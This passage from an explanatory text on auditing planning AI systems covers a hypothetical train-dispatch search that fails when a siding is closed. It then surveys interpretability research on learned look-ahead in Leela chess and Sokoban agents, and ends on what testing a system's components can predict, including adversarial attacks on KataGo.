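| Oracle | with true delays at the leaves and the same 800 visits, the program chooses the express | correct scores alone prevent the failure |
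| Budget | wrong at 800, 3,200 and 12,800 visits; right at 51,200 | more search also prevents it, at 64 times the cost |
| Attacker | in 40 hours on one processor, a program that varies timetables finds 312 failures, 290 of them with a closed siding | closed sidings are a common trigger |
| Tree | express first had a prior of 0.08 and received 31 visits | the search tried the right option and dropped it |
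| Network | marking the short siding as open cuts the predicted delay from 43 to 15 minutes | the closure itself misleads the network |

Either correct scores or a much larger search would save the full 28 minutes, so the auditor could justify blaming either the evaluator or the search. The auditor blames the evaluator because trains cannot wait for a search 64 times as large, and because it makes the error even when no search is running.

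The auditor might write, "At 800 visits, network 14 can overestimate an express train's delay by about half an hour when a siding is closed." The auditor recommends retraining on days when a closed siding made no difference, then repeating every step with a newly trained attacker. Until then, a dispatcher should decide whenever a siding is closed. The auditor should also record that 22 of the attacker's failures involved no closed siding and remain unexplained.

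### Look-ahead inside the network

The audit assumes that only the hand-written search looks ahead and that the network only evaluates the current position. Some networks also look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network with the search switched off. The network has separate activations for each square, so they could test which squares affected its choice of move.

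They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the best move was no longer as good. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square with those from the altered board. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the right first move by a factor of about 6.5, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Doing the same for the most influential square not directly involved reduced the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

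They also found a single connection that carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections, and cutting it lowered the odds by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the player's next move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely and tested only the best line of play, so their results do not show that the network compares alternatives as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions. Sandmann and colleagues found the same look-ahead in the puzzles that Leela gets wrong, where the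 network finds the right continuation but its last layers then override it.

The evidence is stronger for agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. These agents have no search code. Each uses a network with a memory, trained by trial and error, that processes the board several times before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to read from this memory where the agent would later walk and push boxes. These plans improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. In levels with a short and a long route, Bush and colleagues edited the plan in memory to favor the long one. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8 percent of attempts for the agent's own path and 80.6 percent for a box's path, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for edits in random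 directions.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the method from the weights of a similar network. Of its 96 channels, 59 store planned moves. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can form. Clearing what those 59 channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent.

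The planning can also continue from one move to the next. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared Sokoban networks with two and four layers. The smaller network's plans were less complete at first but caught up within a few moves, and the two networks performed almost equally well. A log of a single decision by such an agent would not include planning done several moves earlier.

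So the readable code does not always contain all the search. A Leela search of 800 nodes may look further ahead than its tree shows, because the network can look ahead from each node. When a good move has a low prior, the network may have failed to find the continuation, or it may have found it and overridden it, and the log looks the same in both cases. The definitions of search error and evaluator error still apply however the network computes its scores, because they depend only on the options' scores and true values. But an auditor can learn less about how the system plans from reading the search code than it seems. It is unclear how much look-ahead goes into the evaluator's scores, because the experiments on Leela measured look-ahead in the network's choice of moves, not in its value output.

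### What the parts can predict

An auditor who tests the parts separately can predict whether more search will help. In Leela's difficult puzzles, the value output preferred the right move 97.0 percent of the time, so an auditor could have predicted that even a modest search would correct most of the prior's mistakes, as it did. For best-of-n sampling, an auditor who finds that a verifier gives its very highest scores to bad answers can predict that a large enough n will make results worse. Both predictions require true values for a sample of cases like those the search will reach.

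Examining the parts also helps predict which kinds of state are risky. Rings were rare in KataGo's self-play, and MuZero's model is least accurate for actions the agent seldom takes. In the general set of chess puzzles, a sacrifice is involved in 57 percent of those where Leela's network found the solution and then overrode it, compared with 26 percent of those it solved. A sacrifice is therefore a useful warning sign, but it isn't enough to identify the failures, because the network still solves most of the puzzles that involve one.

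Predicting a particular move is much harder. In an example from Martin and colleagues, Stockfish scored a position and its color-swapped version consistently at every depth from 12 to 19, inconsistently at depths 20, 22 and 24, and consistently again from 25 to 30. Nobody could have predicted this from the search code and a test of the network's average accuracy. An auditor can find out exactly what the program will do by running it with the setup fixed, but that is no longer predicting its behavior from the parts.

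The parts also don't predict how often a new attacker will succeed. The retrained attacker of Wang and colleagues won nearly half its games against the network it trained on, but only 13 percent against a KataGo network of a different design. It had also become weaker against the original victim. A measured win rate shows that an attacker can do at least that well against one network at one search budget, but it sets no upper limit on how well the next attacker will do.
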